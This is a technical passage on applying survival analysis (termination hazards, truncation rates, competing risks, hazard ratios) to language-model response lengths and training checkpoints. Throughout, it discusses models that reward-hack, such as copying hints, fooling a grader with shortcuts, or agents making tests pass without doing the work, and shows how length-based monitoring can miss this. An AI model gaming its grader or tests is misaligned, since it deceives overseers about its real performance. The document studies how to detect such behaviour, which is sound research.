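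The same issue arises with agents, which are models that call outside tools and read the results. *FC-SWE* (2026), which trains models to fix software, counts an attempt as cut off when its total tokens, including tool output, reach a limit, so a model that reads longer files has fewer tokens left for writing. The paper also notes that two training runs can generate similar amounts of text on average but have different shares of cut-off attempts.

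For monitoring, the simplest solution is to give every response the same token limit, regardless of prompt length. If that is impossible, researchers can estimate separate curves for prompts of similar length, so the assumption has to hold only within each group.

### Limits that enter the reward

The token limit affects what researchers can see, and during reinforcement learning it can also change the model. A response without a final answer usually scores zero, so the model gets more reward if it finishes in time.

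Suppose that four of the six unsuccessful responses in the earlier GRPO example had hit the limit. Training would make every token in those four responses less likely, even if some of the responses were close to a correct answer. None of those tokens is an end token, so lowering their probability leaves more for other tokens, including the end token. Training would also directly raise the probability of the end tokens in the two correct responses.

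The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) expresses the incentive through the expected reward for each prompt, which is the probability of finishing within the limit times the accuracy of the responses that finish. If the share of responses that finish rises from 60% to 90% while their accuracy falls from 50% to 45%, the expected reward still rises from 0.30 to about 0.41. A similar change occurred in training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, where roughly 40% of responses were cut off at first. Over the first 100 steps, overall accuracy rose, mainly because more responses finished, while the accuracy of the finished ones fell sharply.

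A rising hazard below the training limit may therefore be an adaptation to the limit. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) use the term "truncation avoidance" for the successful form of this adaptation, in which fewer responses hit the limit and accuracy stays the same or improves. They trained four models with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and rewards that did not depend on whether an answer was right. One reward was the negative of the response's length divided by the limit. The other penalised a combination of response length and uncertainty about the next token.

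The largest change was in Qwen3-8B with the simple length penalty. Between the start of training and the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, the share of cut-off responses fell from 98.3% to 47.1%, and the recorded mean length fell from 4,092 to 3,073 tokens. Accuracy on a set of hard competition problems rose from 1.3% to 42.9%. Recorded mean length fell in all eight combinations of model and reward, by between 0.7% and 24.9%. Because most of the responses were cut off, these are restricted means, and the true change in length is unknown.

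Much of the improvement in mathematics from rewarding brevity seems to come from the model finishing its responses within the token limit, since it could probably solve many of the problems already. On another set of competition problems, the original Qwen3-8B scored 63.3% with a limit of 32,000 tokens but only 9.2% with 4,000. The length penalty raised the score at 4,000 tokens to 36.7%, and an ordinary reward for correct answers raised it to 36.2%.

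The benefit disappeared when performance collapsed with further training. Accuracy also rose for a while when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the rewards between responses, so they don't attribute the gain to the length penalty alone. In a separate run with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, a smaller model's mean response length fell from 11,310 to 8,015 tokens while its accuracy stayed at about 25%.

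Much larger reductions in length do not always lower accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trained two DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics, gave zero reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens, and tested the models with a limit of 32,000. Across five sets of problems, the smaller model's average length fell by 77%, from 10,499 to 2,466 tokens, and the larger one's fell by 69%, from 7,747 to 2,405. Accuracy rose slightly or moderately on every set.

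When training began, all 16 responses to about half of the prompts scored zero, mostly because they were too long, so the model learned nothing from those prompts. Later, nearly 40% of prompts were so easy that all 16 responses scored one. Before the team changed the method, average response length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Replacing both kinds of prompt with more informative ones made the responses grow again after the initial fall. Adaptation to a token limit can therefore raise the hazard well below the limit, and developers shouldn't expect a spike just before it.

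### Is it the limit or a shortcut?

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, provide the best evidence that models learn the limit itself. They trained three small models with different token limits, then tested them on competition mathematics with much higher limits. Gemma and Nemotron models trained with a limit of about 1,000 tokens wrote about 1,000 tokens on average, and those trained with a limit of 2,000 wrote between 1,900 and 2,000. Before training, both averaged more than 6,000. The third model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 27,300 tokens to 5,000 after training with a limit of 4,000, and to 6,200 after training with a limit of 8,000.

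After adapting to the 4,000-token limit, the trained Qwen model was 35 percentage points more accurate than the original at that limit, but 30 points less accurate with 64,000 tokens available. The researchers also tried deleting the model's answer, adding the word "Wait" and making it continue. The model used more tokens, but its accuracy on these problems at the high limit didn't improve. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself, not just taught the model to stop early.

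The contrast with DLER is hard to explain, since both teams trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. But they used different base models and training recipes, and the Qwen model's original accuracy kept rising beyond 32,000 tokens, so a short limit could reduce its accuracy more. The losses in *Budget Internalization* were also much smaller on science and programming problems.

A developer could test whether adaptation to the token limit is causing a rising hazard by training two copies of the model that differ only in the limit, then comparing their hazards on the same prompts. If the hazard rises later in the response under the higher limit, the limit is probably responsible. A rise caused by copying a hint should stay at about the same position. Nobody has published this comparison with hazards, although the average response lengths of the Gemma and Nemotron models changed as expected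 if models adapt to the limit.

Testing a checkpoint with a higher token limit shows what happens to responses that would otherwise be cut off. This matters because the model received no reward signal for anything it would have written beyond the training limit. However, testing one checkpoint this way wouldn't settle the question, because the model normally has no information about the limit, so its termination hazard at earlier positions stays the same.

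### Leaving cut-off responses out of training

Developers can try to remove the pressure to finish by masking cut-off responses, so that training ignores them. *DAPO* (2025) explains that without masking, a zero or negative score can punish sound reasoning just for being long. The paper also proposes a penalty that grows gradually as a response approaches the maximum length.

Masking cut-off responses also changes the hazard. In the strictest version the Skywork team tried, these responses didn't affect the model or the group average. Training then measured only the accuracy of finished responses, which rose, but the share of cut-off responses also kept rising and overall accuracy fell. The Skywork report calls this a form of reward hacking, and it would show up as a falling hazard below the limit. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) likewise found that masking more cut-off responses made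 lengths grow faster towards the limit.

Other results on masking cut-off responses are mixed. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), the share of cut-off attempts fell from 28.9% to 2.3% in a run with masking, while in a run without masking it rose from 29% to 39% and the reward collapsed. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking helped when the token limit was short but not when it was about 32,000 tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run where so many good responses hit the limit that masking discarded most of the data and learning stalled, a problem that was fixed by raising the limit. A developer therefore needs to know how each training run treated cut-off responses before comparing their hazards.

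### The truncation rate as a diagnostic

The first number to check is the truncation rate, the share of responses that hit the limit. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the same 1,319 school mathematics problems with different limits. At 8 tokens, every response was cut off and accuracy was 0.08%. At 256 tokens, 59.2% were cut off and accuracy was about 52%. At 1,024 tokens, 0.2% were cut off and accuracy was 93.2%. In a companion run, the average number of tokens used rose only from 235 at a limit of 256 to 290 at a limit of 1,024, so it would be hard to tell from the recorded mean how serious the problem was.

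The truncation rate can change during training for several reasons. *PAEC* (2026) reports that about a tenth of responses hit a limit of 3,072 tokens at first and far fewer did later, and it attributes the drop to gradual adaptation. In *GlyphBench* (2026), training on visual puzzles and games reduced the truncation rate on a separate set of reasoning problems from 22.6% to 6.5%, and training on mathematics or code also reduced it. A rise in the rate can be a clearer warning than a fall. When *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reproduced a reward that added points for longer responses, 52.9% of responses were cut off by step 54 and performance deteriorated badly.

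Verma recommends raising the limit on a small sample until the truncation rate is close to zero and accuracy stops improving. With reasoning models, this can take a lot of compute or be impossible. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), about half of a model's responses hit a limit of 3,072 tokens, and about a fifth still hit a limit of 8,192. The original Qwen3.5-4B in *Budget Internalization* failed to finish 45% of its answers to programming problems even with 64,000 tokens.

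Developers who can't eliminate cut-off responses can still compare hazards up to the token limit. They should use the same limit for every checkpoint, preferably well above the training limit, and report the truncation rate next to each hazard curve. They could also treat hitting the limit as a separate outcome from the ways a model can finish a response.

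## Different ways for a response to end

The termination hazard counts a correct solution, a wrong answer and a copied hint as the same event. Statisticians distinguish mutually exclusive endings like these by treating them as competing risks. A response that has ended with a copied hint can no longer end with a proper derivation, just as a patient who dies of cancer can no longer die of heart disease.

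Let $J$ be the way in which a response ends. The cause-specific hazard of a particular way $k$ is

$$h_k(t) = P(T = t,\; J = k \mid T \ge t),$$

the probability that a response ends at position $t$ in way $k$, given that it has not ended earlier in any way. Monterrubio-Gómez, Constantine-Cooke and Vallejos (2022), in *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis*, give this definition for time measured in discrete steps. The cause-specific hazards add up to the termination hazard $h(t)$.

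The cumulative incidence of $k$ is the probability of having ended in that way by position $t$:

$$F_k(t) = P(T \le t,\; J = k) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} S(s-1)\,h_k(s).$$

Each term multiplies the share of responses still running just before position $s$ by the probability that such a response ends there in way $k$. At every position, the cumulative incidences and the share still running add up to 1.

Researchers can estimate a cause-specific hazard as before, but counting only the endings in way $k$. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* also describes a regression version, the multinomial logit model. It works like the earlier yes-or-no regression, except that each bin's label is either "still running" or one of the ways of ending.

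Stored end-token probabilities give the total hazard but not how it divides among the different ways of ending. To find that, a grader would have to score the unfinished text at each position as if the response had stopped there. If $g_k$ is 1 when the text so far would count as ending in way $k$ and 0 otherwise, then $h_k(t) = E[e_t\,g_k \mid T \ge t]$. Grading every position would take many grader calls, but researchers could skip positions where the end token is very unlikely.

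Using the Kaplan-Meier estimator for one way of ending, with all other endings treated as censored, and reading one minus the curve as the share of responses that end that way overstates the share. In *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, Austin, Lee and Fine (2016) estimated the risk of cardiovascular death within five years for patients hospitalised with heart failure. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which describes the risk if nobody died of anything else, was 43.0%, while the cumulative incidence was 36.8%.

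These data also can't show what would have happened in that world to any particular response. Monterrubio-Gómez and colleagues note that recovering when the other events would have occurred requires untestable assumptions. If a response ended with a copied hint, a developer can't tell from that ending whether the model would otherwise have solved the problem.

### Fine and Gray's alternative

A cumulative incidence depends on all the cause-specific hazards, because they all affect how many responses are still running. Suppose that in every interval a running response has a 0.20 chance of ending in genuine success and a 0.10 chance of ending in failure. Then two thirds of responses eventually succeed. If training adds a shortcut with a hazard of 0.20 and changes nothing else, only two fifths genuinely succeed. The hazard of genuine success is still 0.20, but the shortcut ends many responses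 before they can succeed.

In 1999, Fine and Gray proposed a different hazard that follows the cumulative incidence directly. Berger and Schmid (2020), in *Assessing the Calibration of Subdistribution Hazard Models in Discrete Time*, give the version for discrete steps:

$$\lambda_k(t) = P\bigl(T = t,\; J = k \mid T \ge t \text{ or } (T < t \text{ and } J \ne k)\bigr).$$

This subdistribution hazard keeps responses in the denominator after they have ended in some other way, although they can't end again. In return, the cumulative incidence follows from it alone:

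$$F_k(t) = 1 - \prod_{s=1}^{t}\bigl(1 - \lambda_k(s)\bigr).$$

Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, acknowledge that most people find the enlarged denominator unnatural. They connect the two hazards through what they call the reduction factor, the share of the denominator that is really still running. In discrete steps,

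$$\lambda_k(t) = h_k(t)\,\frac{S(t-1)}{1 - F_k(t-1)}.$$

In the example, the subdistribution hazard of genuine success is 0.20 in the first interval with or without the shortcut. In the second interval it is $0.20 \times 0.7/0.8 = 0.175$ without the shortcut and $0.20 \times 0.5/0.8 = 0.125$ with it.

Austin and colleagues found a similar difference in their heart patients. Cancer multiplied the cause-specific hazard of cardiac death by 0.96, almost no effect, but multiplied the subdistribution hazard by 0.82. Among patients still alive, those with cancer died of heart disease at about the same rate as those without it, but a smaller share of them ever did, presumably because more died of something else first.

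A developer who wants to know where the model's behaviour changed should use the cause-specific hazard, which describes what running responses do next. The subdistribution hazard instead shows how a change affects the share of all responses that end in a given way. Putter and colleagues point out that it is useless for predicting the rest of a running response, because its value also depends on the responses that have already ended.

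The Fine-Gray approach is probably unnecessary for comparing checkpoints. If every response has the same token limit, the cumulative incidence at any position below it is the fraction of all responses that have ended in way $k$ by then. A regression model becomes useful when limits differ or when researchers want to adjust for the type of prompt. Even then, Monterrubio-Gómez and colleagues warn that separate Fine-Gray models can predict probabilities that add up to more than 1.

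### When the token limit is an outcome

Reaching the token limit can count as right-censoring or as an outcome, depending on the question. The response is censored if researchers want to know how the model would have continued, because the limit stopped them from observing the rest. If they want to know what a user received, being cut off is an outcome, and usually a bad one. It is also an outcome in training, where a cut-off response often receives zero reward.

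When all responses have the same length limit, the hazards below that limit are the same whether cut-off responses are treated as censored or as a separate outcome. The choice does affect the accuracy figure. Leaving out cut-off responses gives the accuracy of finished responses, while counting them as an outcome gives the share of all responses that are correct. The largest competing-risks study of language models shows that these two figures can rank two models differently.

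### CRATER

Jiang and colleagues, whose prime-factor question appeared earlier, published a method called CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning) in November 2026. It treats correct and incorrect completion as competing events, and responses that hit the token limit as censored. They used 2,787 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and drew ten responses to each question from each of ten model configurations. Of the 278,700 responses, 3.4% hit the limit of 4,096 tokens. A program checked the final answers of the rest against the reference solutions.

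The table gives the outcomes for four of the models on the 1,387 questions that the team kept for evaluation.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Cut off | Accuracy of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemma4-31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |

Qwen3.5-9B does slightly better than Gemma4-31B on finished responses alone, but nine points worse across all responses. It mostly fails by running out of tokens, while the two smaller Qwen models near the top of the table mostly fail by giving wrong answers.

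CRATER measures position as a fraction $s$ of the token limit and treats it as continuous, so its hazards are rates, not probabilities. For question features $x$, model $m$ and type of completion $k$, the hazard is

$$h_k(s \mid x, m) = \exp\bigl\{x^\top \beta_k + \log s + \alpha_{km}(s)\bigr\}.$$

The first term accounts for the question. Jiang and colleagues used an existing model to turn each question's text into 4,096 numbers, then condensed these into ten features that separate the questions by subject and difficulty. The second term is a common trend, and the third is a line that can bend at up to 18 positions, with its own shape for each model and type of completion. A penalty on changes in slope keeps the line from following random noise.

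The team fitted the model by maximising the probability of the observed data, subject to that penalty. A finished response contributes the probability of lasting until its final length and then ending the way it did, while a cut-off response contributes only the probability of lasting until the limit.

The coefficients show why it helps to separate correct and incorrect completions. A one-standard-deviation increase in the first difficulty feature roughly halves the hazard of correct completion but lowers the hazard of incorrect completion by only about 7%. Wrong answers therefore make up a larger share of endings, although they don't arrive faster.

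The hazard of correct completion rises early and then falls for all ten models. The hazard of incorrect completion varies more across models. It peaks later than the hazard of correct completion for both Qwen2.5 models and stays high in long responses for both Qwen3 models. For these four models and Gemma4-31B, once a response is long enough, it is more likely to end at the next step with a wrong answer than with a right one.

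The mixture of questions may again explain the falling hazard of correct completion. Easy questions leave the pool first, so the hazard can fall even if the model doesn't become less likely to solve a given problem as it writes more. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) makes the same objection to some analysts who plotted agents' success rates against the time people need for each task and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. Zhao proves that many such curves could equally come from tasks with constant hazards, as long as the hazards differ between tasks. In a simulation with constant hazards, a fit that ignored these differences gave a shape parameter of 0.53, where 1 means a constant hazard and lower values mean a falling one.

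CRATER's ten features account for some, but apparently not all, of the differences between questions. Its estimates for single responses imply a 90% chance, on average, that at least one of ten attempts at a question is correct within 512 tokens, but the actual figure was 51%. Jiang and colleagues attribute such gaps to errors in the single-response estimates and to remaining differences between questions. If a model almost never answers some questions correctly, ten attempts help much less than the calculation assumes.

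They also tested how much each part of the model contributes, using the integrated Brier score. This is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities over all token budgets, so lower scores are better.

| Version of the model | Score on evaluation questions |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0910 |
| Hazards don't vary with position | 0.0939 |
| No information about the question | 0.0973 |
| Neither | 0.0996 |

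Position in the response improves the predictions by only 3.0%, compared with 6.4% for information about the question. Position matters more for some predictions, such as success over repeated attempts. After a further correction for differences between questions, the full model's average error in predicting this was 0.009, compared with 0.064 for the version whose hazards don't vary with position.

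CRATER predicts which model and token budget will answer a question correctly at the lowest cost. One version cost 53% less than sending every evaluation question to Gemma4-31B, while the share of correct responses fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. The prices were hypothetical, and most of the chosen actions kept the full token budget, so the savings are weak evidence for the value of choosing a budget.

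Jiang and colleagues did not compare checkpoints or look for reward hacking. A developer could let $m$ stand for checkpoints instead of models, but this would be a new use of the method. The study covers only mathematics problems with checkable answers, under one set of sampling settings and with thinking mode switched off. It also leaves out the probabilities that models compute while writing, including those of the end token. The labels come from a program that compares only final answers, so it would label a response correct even if the model reached the right answer through a shortcut.

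### Two checkpoints with identical lengths

That last limitation could make it impossible to detect reward hacking. In the following invented example, each hazard is constant across intervals.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of genuine success | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hazard of shortcut | 0 | 0.15 |
| Hazard of failure | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Termination hazard | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Eventual share that pass the grader | 2/3 | 5/6 |
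| Eventual share of genuine successes | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Because the hazards are constant, the share of responses that eventually end in a given way is the hazard for that ending divided by the total hazard. After training, genuine success accounts for $0.10/0.30$, or one third, of responses. The grader doesn't distinguish shortcuts from genuine successes, so its pass rate is $(0.10 + 0.15)/0.30$, or five sixths.

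Out of 1,000 responses, 300 end in the first interval, 210 in the second and 147 in the third, both before and after training. The mean length, the histogram and the survival function are unchanged, as is the average end-token probability in each interval. The share of genuine successes has halved, but no measure based on length alone could detect this.

Splitting the hazard into success and failure doesn't help if the labels come from the grader that the model has learned to fool. The hazard of "success" then rises from 0.20 to 0.25, and the hazard of failure falls from 0.10 to 0.05. A developer would conclude that the model had become better at the task.

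Medical statisticians have methods for handling labels with errors, but these methods need reliable information from another source. *Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data* (Balanos, Yiannoutsos and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an HIV study in which the recorded type of event is sometimes wrong. One remedy is to establish the true type for a subset of patients. The paper's method is for studies without such a subset and uses error rates from a separate study.

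Error rates measured elsewhere are risky to use when a model is learning to exploit its grader, because training changes them. In the example, every response that passes before training is genuine, but 60% of those that pass afterwards are shortcuts. A correction based on the earlier checkpoint would therefore correct nothing. Developers need new independent labels for each checkpoint, for instance from human reviewers or tests not used in the reward.

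A few such labels would be enough to detect the reward hacking here without a hazard model. If reviewers checked 50 passing responses from each checkpoint, they would find no shortcuts in the first batch and about 30 in the second. This raises the question of what the hazard model adds.

A rise in the termination hazard might help reviewers decide which responses to check. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses take a shortcut, and all 50 end in the first interval, along with 50 honest short answers. Reviewers who check 40 responses at random will find two shortcuts on average, but if they check 40 from the first interval, they will find about 20. *Orthogonal Validation-Augmented Cox Regression with Internally Validated Failure Indicators* (2026) covers this kind of targeted review in medical records, where every record has an error-prone label and experts check only some. Reviewers may concentrate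 on suspicious records, provided that the choice depends only on recorded information and the analysis accounts for how the records were chosen.

In the identical-length example, however, the termination hazard doesn't help reviewers find shortcuts, because after training, shortcuts make up half of the endings in every interval. The hazard can reduce the number of labels needed only if shortcut responses tend to end at different points from honest ones.

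With independent labels, cause-specific hazards can also help explain a change in when responses end. For example, GRPO can make incorrect answers longer, which would lower the hazard of failure without necessarily affecting the hazard of success. Mean response length alone wouldn't distinguish this from more careful work on every problem.

### When agents decide to stop

Agents work in steps, such as running a command or opening a file, so the natural unit of time is often the step. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes ways of measuring agents' reliability, a run ends when the agent calls a "finish" function or reaches the step limit. An agent can call the function because it has completed the task, because it mistakes an unfinished task for a finished one, or because it has made the tests pass without doing the work. These are competing risks, as they are for a single response.

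*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses hazards to study when agents choose to stop. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a reward of 1 and end the run, or wait. If it waited until the end, it got 2. The study covers 84,540 runs from eight models, with varied prompts. Some told the agent that it was a child, for example, or that it craved marshmallows.

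They fitted a discrete-time logistic regression of the kind described earlier, with steps in place of bins:

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1 - h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + x_i^\top\beta.$$

Here, $h_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ claims the reward at step $t$, given that it has not done so before. Each step has its own baseline $\alpha_t$, and $x_i$ describes the model and the prompt. Telling the agent that it was a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of claiming by 8.65. If the adult version had a 1% chance of claiming at some step, the child version would have about an 8% chance. Requiring the agent to question itself before acting raised the odds by 10%, and letting it see what other agents did made almost no difference.

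Agents claimed the reward early in 14,025 runs, about one in six. Across all runs, 6.2% claimed at the first opportunity, and the hazard was low after that. But the hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, spiked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaked once early and once late for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral. The regression can't fully represent these differences because it shifts the same baseline curve up or down for each model.

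The team treated runs that reached step 20 without a claim as censored. This is correct for estimating the hazard of claiming at each step, but unlike a calculation that was cut off, these runs are complete. The agent has won the larger reward and the game is over, so there is no later claim to miss. Waiting until step 20 is therefore one of the ways a run can end, and here it is the best outcome.

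Bogdanov and colleagues also examined the agents' reasoning just before each early claim. A language model sorted these texts into seven categories, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 200, with good agreement. The stated reason was impulse or craving for 43% of claims in the first six steps and 16% in the last six. Among the claims in the last six steps, the reasoning weighed costs and benefits in 42% and mentioned fatigue in 20%. The hazard curve shows when agents stop, and these texts suggest that they stop for different reasons at different times. The researchers caution that the stated reasons may not be the real causes.

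This experiment is close to the proposed procedure for monitoring fine-tuning, but it changed the prompts, not the models, and the agents had only two possible actions. It doesn't show whether the same approach would reveal a shortcut learned during training.

### Reasoning and answering as successive stages

In reasoning models, the end-of-thinking marker and the end token close successive stages of the same response. One doesn't rule out the other, so they aren't competing risks.

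Let $R$ be the position of the marker and $A$ the number of further tokens up to and including the end token. The total length is $T = R + A$, and

$$P(T = t) = \sum_{r} P(R = r)\,P(A = t - r \mid R = r).$$

The reasoning and the answer have separate hazards. The reasoning hazard is the probability that the reasoning ends at a given position if it hasn't ended before then. The answer hazard is the probability that the answer ends a given number of tokens after the marker if it hasn't ended before then. A response cut off during the reasoning is censored in the first stage and never enters the second.

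Suppose training shortens the reasoning by 300 tokens and lengthens the answer by 300. The total length stays the same, but both stage hazards change. A model that has learned to copy a hint might well end its reasoning earlier and still write a full-length answer that justifies the hint. Nobody has tested this prediction with stage hazards.

Competing risks can still occur within a stage. An answer can end correctly or incorrectly, and the reasoning can end because the model produces the marker or because the software inserts it. Koh and colleagues showed why the last distinction matters when they tested two methods of inserting the marker early in four models' reasoning. Two of the models later produced another marker in an average of 16% to 34% of responses, while the other two did so in less than 3%. Responses with another marker typically had answers more than twice as long as the rest.

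The extra text looks like reasoning that the software had interrupted. For one 14-billion-parameter model, nearly all occurrences of the word "Wait" came before the second marker. The more reasoning the software had cut, the longer the model wrote before producing that marker (correlation of 0.67). The text after the second marker resembled a normal answer, and its length correlated with the length of the answer the model gave when uninterrupted (0.71).

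Koh and colleagues reduced this behaviour by making the model attend more to the inserted marker. Of 99 mathematics responses that had originally contained a second marker, only 19% still did, and their length fell from 1,678 tokens to 777. But accuracy on those problems also fell, from 92% to 80%, so the model seems to have needed some of the extra reasoning.

If software inserts the end-of-reasoning marker, some tokens counted as part of the answer are really reasoning, which makes the hazard of ending the answer look too low. A checkpoint that tends to reason for longer has more of its reasoning counted as answer under the same cut-off, so it could appear to have learned to write longer answers. Developers can avoid this by comparing checkpoints on responses in which the model decides when to stop reasoning. If they can't switch the insertion off, they should at least record the source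 of each marker and start the answer stage at the last one.

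## Comparing checkpoints with hazard ratios

To compare two checkpoints at a given position, a developer can divide the new checkpoint's termination hazard by the old one's. The result is the hazard ratio:

$$HR(t) = \frac{h_{\text{new}}(t)}{h_{\text{old}}(t)}.$$

A ratio of 2 at some position means that responses that reach it are twice as likely to end there under the new checkpoint. Developers can compute the same ratio for cause-specific hazards if they have reliable labels for how the responses ended.

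If the ratio is the same at every position, the two checkpoints have proportional hazards. The Cox model, which is by far the most popular regression for medical survival data according to Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, assumes this. Let $z$ be 0 for the old checkpoint and 1 for the new one. Then

$$h(t \mid z) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta z},$$

where the baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ can have any shape and $e^{\beta}$ is the hazard ratio. (A similar title can cause confusion here: Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, connects the Cox model to Bradley-Terry reward models, but those hazards run over how good a response is, not over token positions.)

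The Cox model treats time as continuous, so in theory no two events coincide. Response lengths are whole numbers of tokens, and many responses end at the same one. For data with many such ties, *Survival prediction models* suggests a discrete-time model instead. The discrete-time logistic regression that Bogdanov and colleagues used for agents needs only extra terms for the checkpoint:

$$\log\frac{h_j}{1-h_j} = \alpha_j + \beta z + \gamma_j z.$$

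Here $h_j$ is the hazard in bin $j$, $\alpha_j$ describes the old checkpoint, and $\beta$ is the shift from the old checkpoint to the new one in the first bin. The interaction terms $\gamma_j$ let the shift differ in later bins (with $\gamma_1 = 0$). Without them, the shift is the same in every bin, so the two hazard curves cannot cross.

### Odds ratios and bin width

In the logistic model, $e^{\beta}$ is an odds ratio, where the odds are $h/(1-h)$. The odds ratio is close to the hazard ratio when hazards are small. If the hazard rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the hazard ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the hazard ratio is 1.6 and the odds ratio is 4.

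Wide bins have large hazards, so the choice of bins affects the result. A variant of the model avoids this by putting $\log(-\log(1-h_j))$, the complementary log-log function, on the left-hand side. The quantity $-\log(1-h)$ simply adds up over the tokens in a bin, so the ratio between two checkpoints doesn't depend on how many tokens the bin contains. Suppose the hazard per token doubles everywhere, from 0.002 to 0.004:

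| | Bins of 50 tokens | Bins of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the bins' hazards | 1.91 | 1.37 |
| Odds ratio (logistic) | 2.11 | 3.73 |
| Ratio from the complementary log-log model | 2.00 | 2.00 |

*Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data* also recommends this version when events can happen at any point within a bin, as endings can here. In its example model, a predictor's effect changes linearly over time. A linear effect can't represent a hazard that rises only around token 50, so a developer looking for shortcuts should give each bin its own $\gamma_j$ or use a flexible curve.

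If the regression has a separate $\gamma_j$ for every bin and no other predictors, it reproduces the hazards that a developer would get by counting. It is useful when the developer wants to smooth the curve or adjust for the prompt.

### Running the comparison

Both checkpoints should answer the same stored prompts, with the same sampling settings and token limit. The prompts also have to offer the same shortcuts as the training data, so in the quiz they must include hints the model could copy.

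Each checkpoint should answer each prompt several times, because only repeated samples can show whether a short response is a fluke or typical of that prompt. The developer then divides each response into bins and fits the model, with one row of data per response and bin as before. Bins also keep the data manageable. With 10,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each, one row per token would make ten million rows, while bins of 50 tokens would make 200,000. *Comparing multilevel and Bayesian spatial random effects survival models*, a study of cancer survival, used yearly intervals for the same reason, since months or days would have made its data 12 to 300 times larger.

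The precision of a hazard ratio depends mostly on the number of endings. If hazards are small and responses are independent, the standard error of its logarithm is about $\sqrt{1/d_{\text{old}} + 1/d_{\text{new}}}$, where $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of endings in the bin from the old and new checkpoints. With ten endings from each checkpoint, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.4 to 2.4 when the true ratio is 1. With 100 from each, the range narrows to about 0.76 to 1.32. Few responses reach the last few bins, so the ratios there are often too noisy to use.

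Responses to the same prompt are not independent. Suppose a developer has ten responses to each of 500 prompts, and the correlation between two responses to the same prompt is 0.5. By the usual formula for clustered data, the 5,000 responses contain about as much information as $5{,}000/(1 + 9 \times 0.5)$, or roughly 900, independent ones. A standard way to account for this is to bootstrap over prompts. The developer draws 500 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each one from both checkpoints, recalculates the ratios, and repeats this a few hundred times. The spread of the ratios shows their uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues did this for the CRATER hazards, resampling questions 200 times to get 95% bands around their curves.

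The final product is a plot of the hazard ratio by position, on a logarithmic scale so that a doubling and a halving look equally large. A plot of the hazards themselves belongs next to it, because a tenfold rise from 0.00001 to 0.0001 looks dramatic as a ratio but affects hardly any responses.

### Why one overall ratio is not enough

A single hazard ratio for a pair of checkpoints can be meaningless if their hazard curves cross. In the earlier example of two checkpoints with the same mean length, B's hazard was 4 times A's in the first interval, 0.38 times in the second and 0.25 times in the third. The Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard way of averaging ratios over groups, gives an overall hazard ratio of 0.76 for the three intervals. This suggests that B is a bit less likely to stop than A, even though B ended 300 more responses than A in the first interval.

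The average also depends on the token limit. The same calculation gives 1.24 with a limit at the end of the second interval and 4 with a limit at the end of the first. Two teams using different limits could therefore report opposite changes for the same pair of checkpoints. Bartlett and colleagues note the same problem with the Cox model. When the true hazard ratio varies over time, the model estimates a weighted average that depends on when observation stopped.

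### A falling ratio without a falling hazard

Plotting the ratio by position solves this problem but not a more serious one caused by the mixture of prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are quick, with a hazard of 0.5 in every interval, and half are slow, with a hazard of 0.1. Training raises the hazard of the quick prompts to 0.8 and does not change the hazard of the slow ones. Each checkpoint generates 1,000 responses to each kind of prompt.

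| Interval | Old: still running | Old: end here | Old: hazard | New: still running | New: end here | New: hazard | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 600 | 0.30 | 2,000 | 900 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 340 | 0.24 | 1,100 | 250 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1,060 | 206 | 0.19 | 850 | 113 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

No prompt's hazard fell, although a developer who looked only at the ratios would conclude that the new checkpoint stops sooner in short responses and keeps going for longer in long ones. The new checkpoint finishes most of the quick prompts in the first interval, so they make up only 5% of its responses still running in the third, compared with 24% for the old checkpoint. The old checkpoint's remaining responses therefore end sooner. Eventually almost all the remaining responses under both checkpoints come from slow prompts, and the ratio rises back towards 1.

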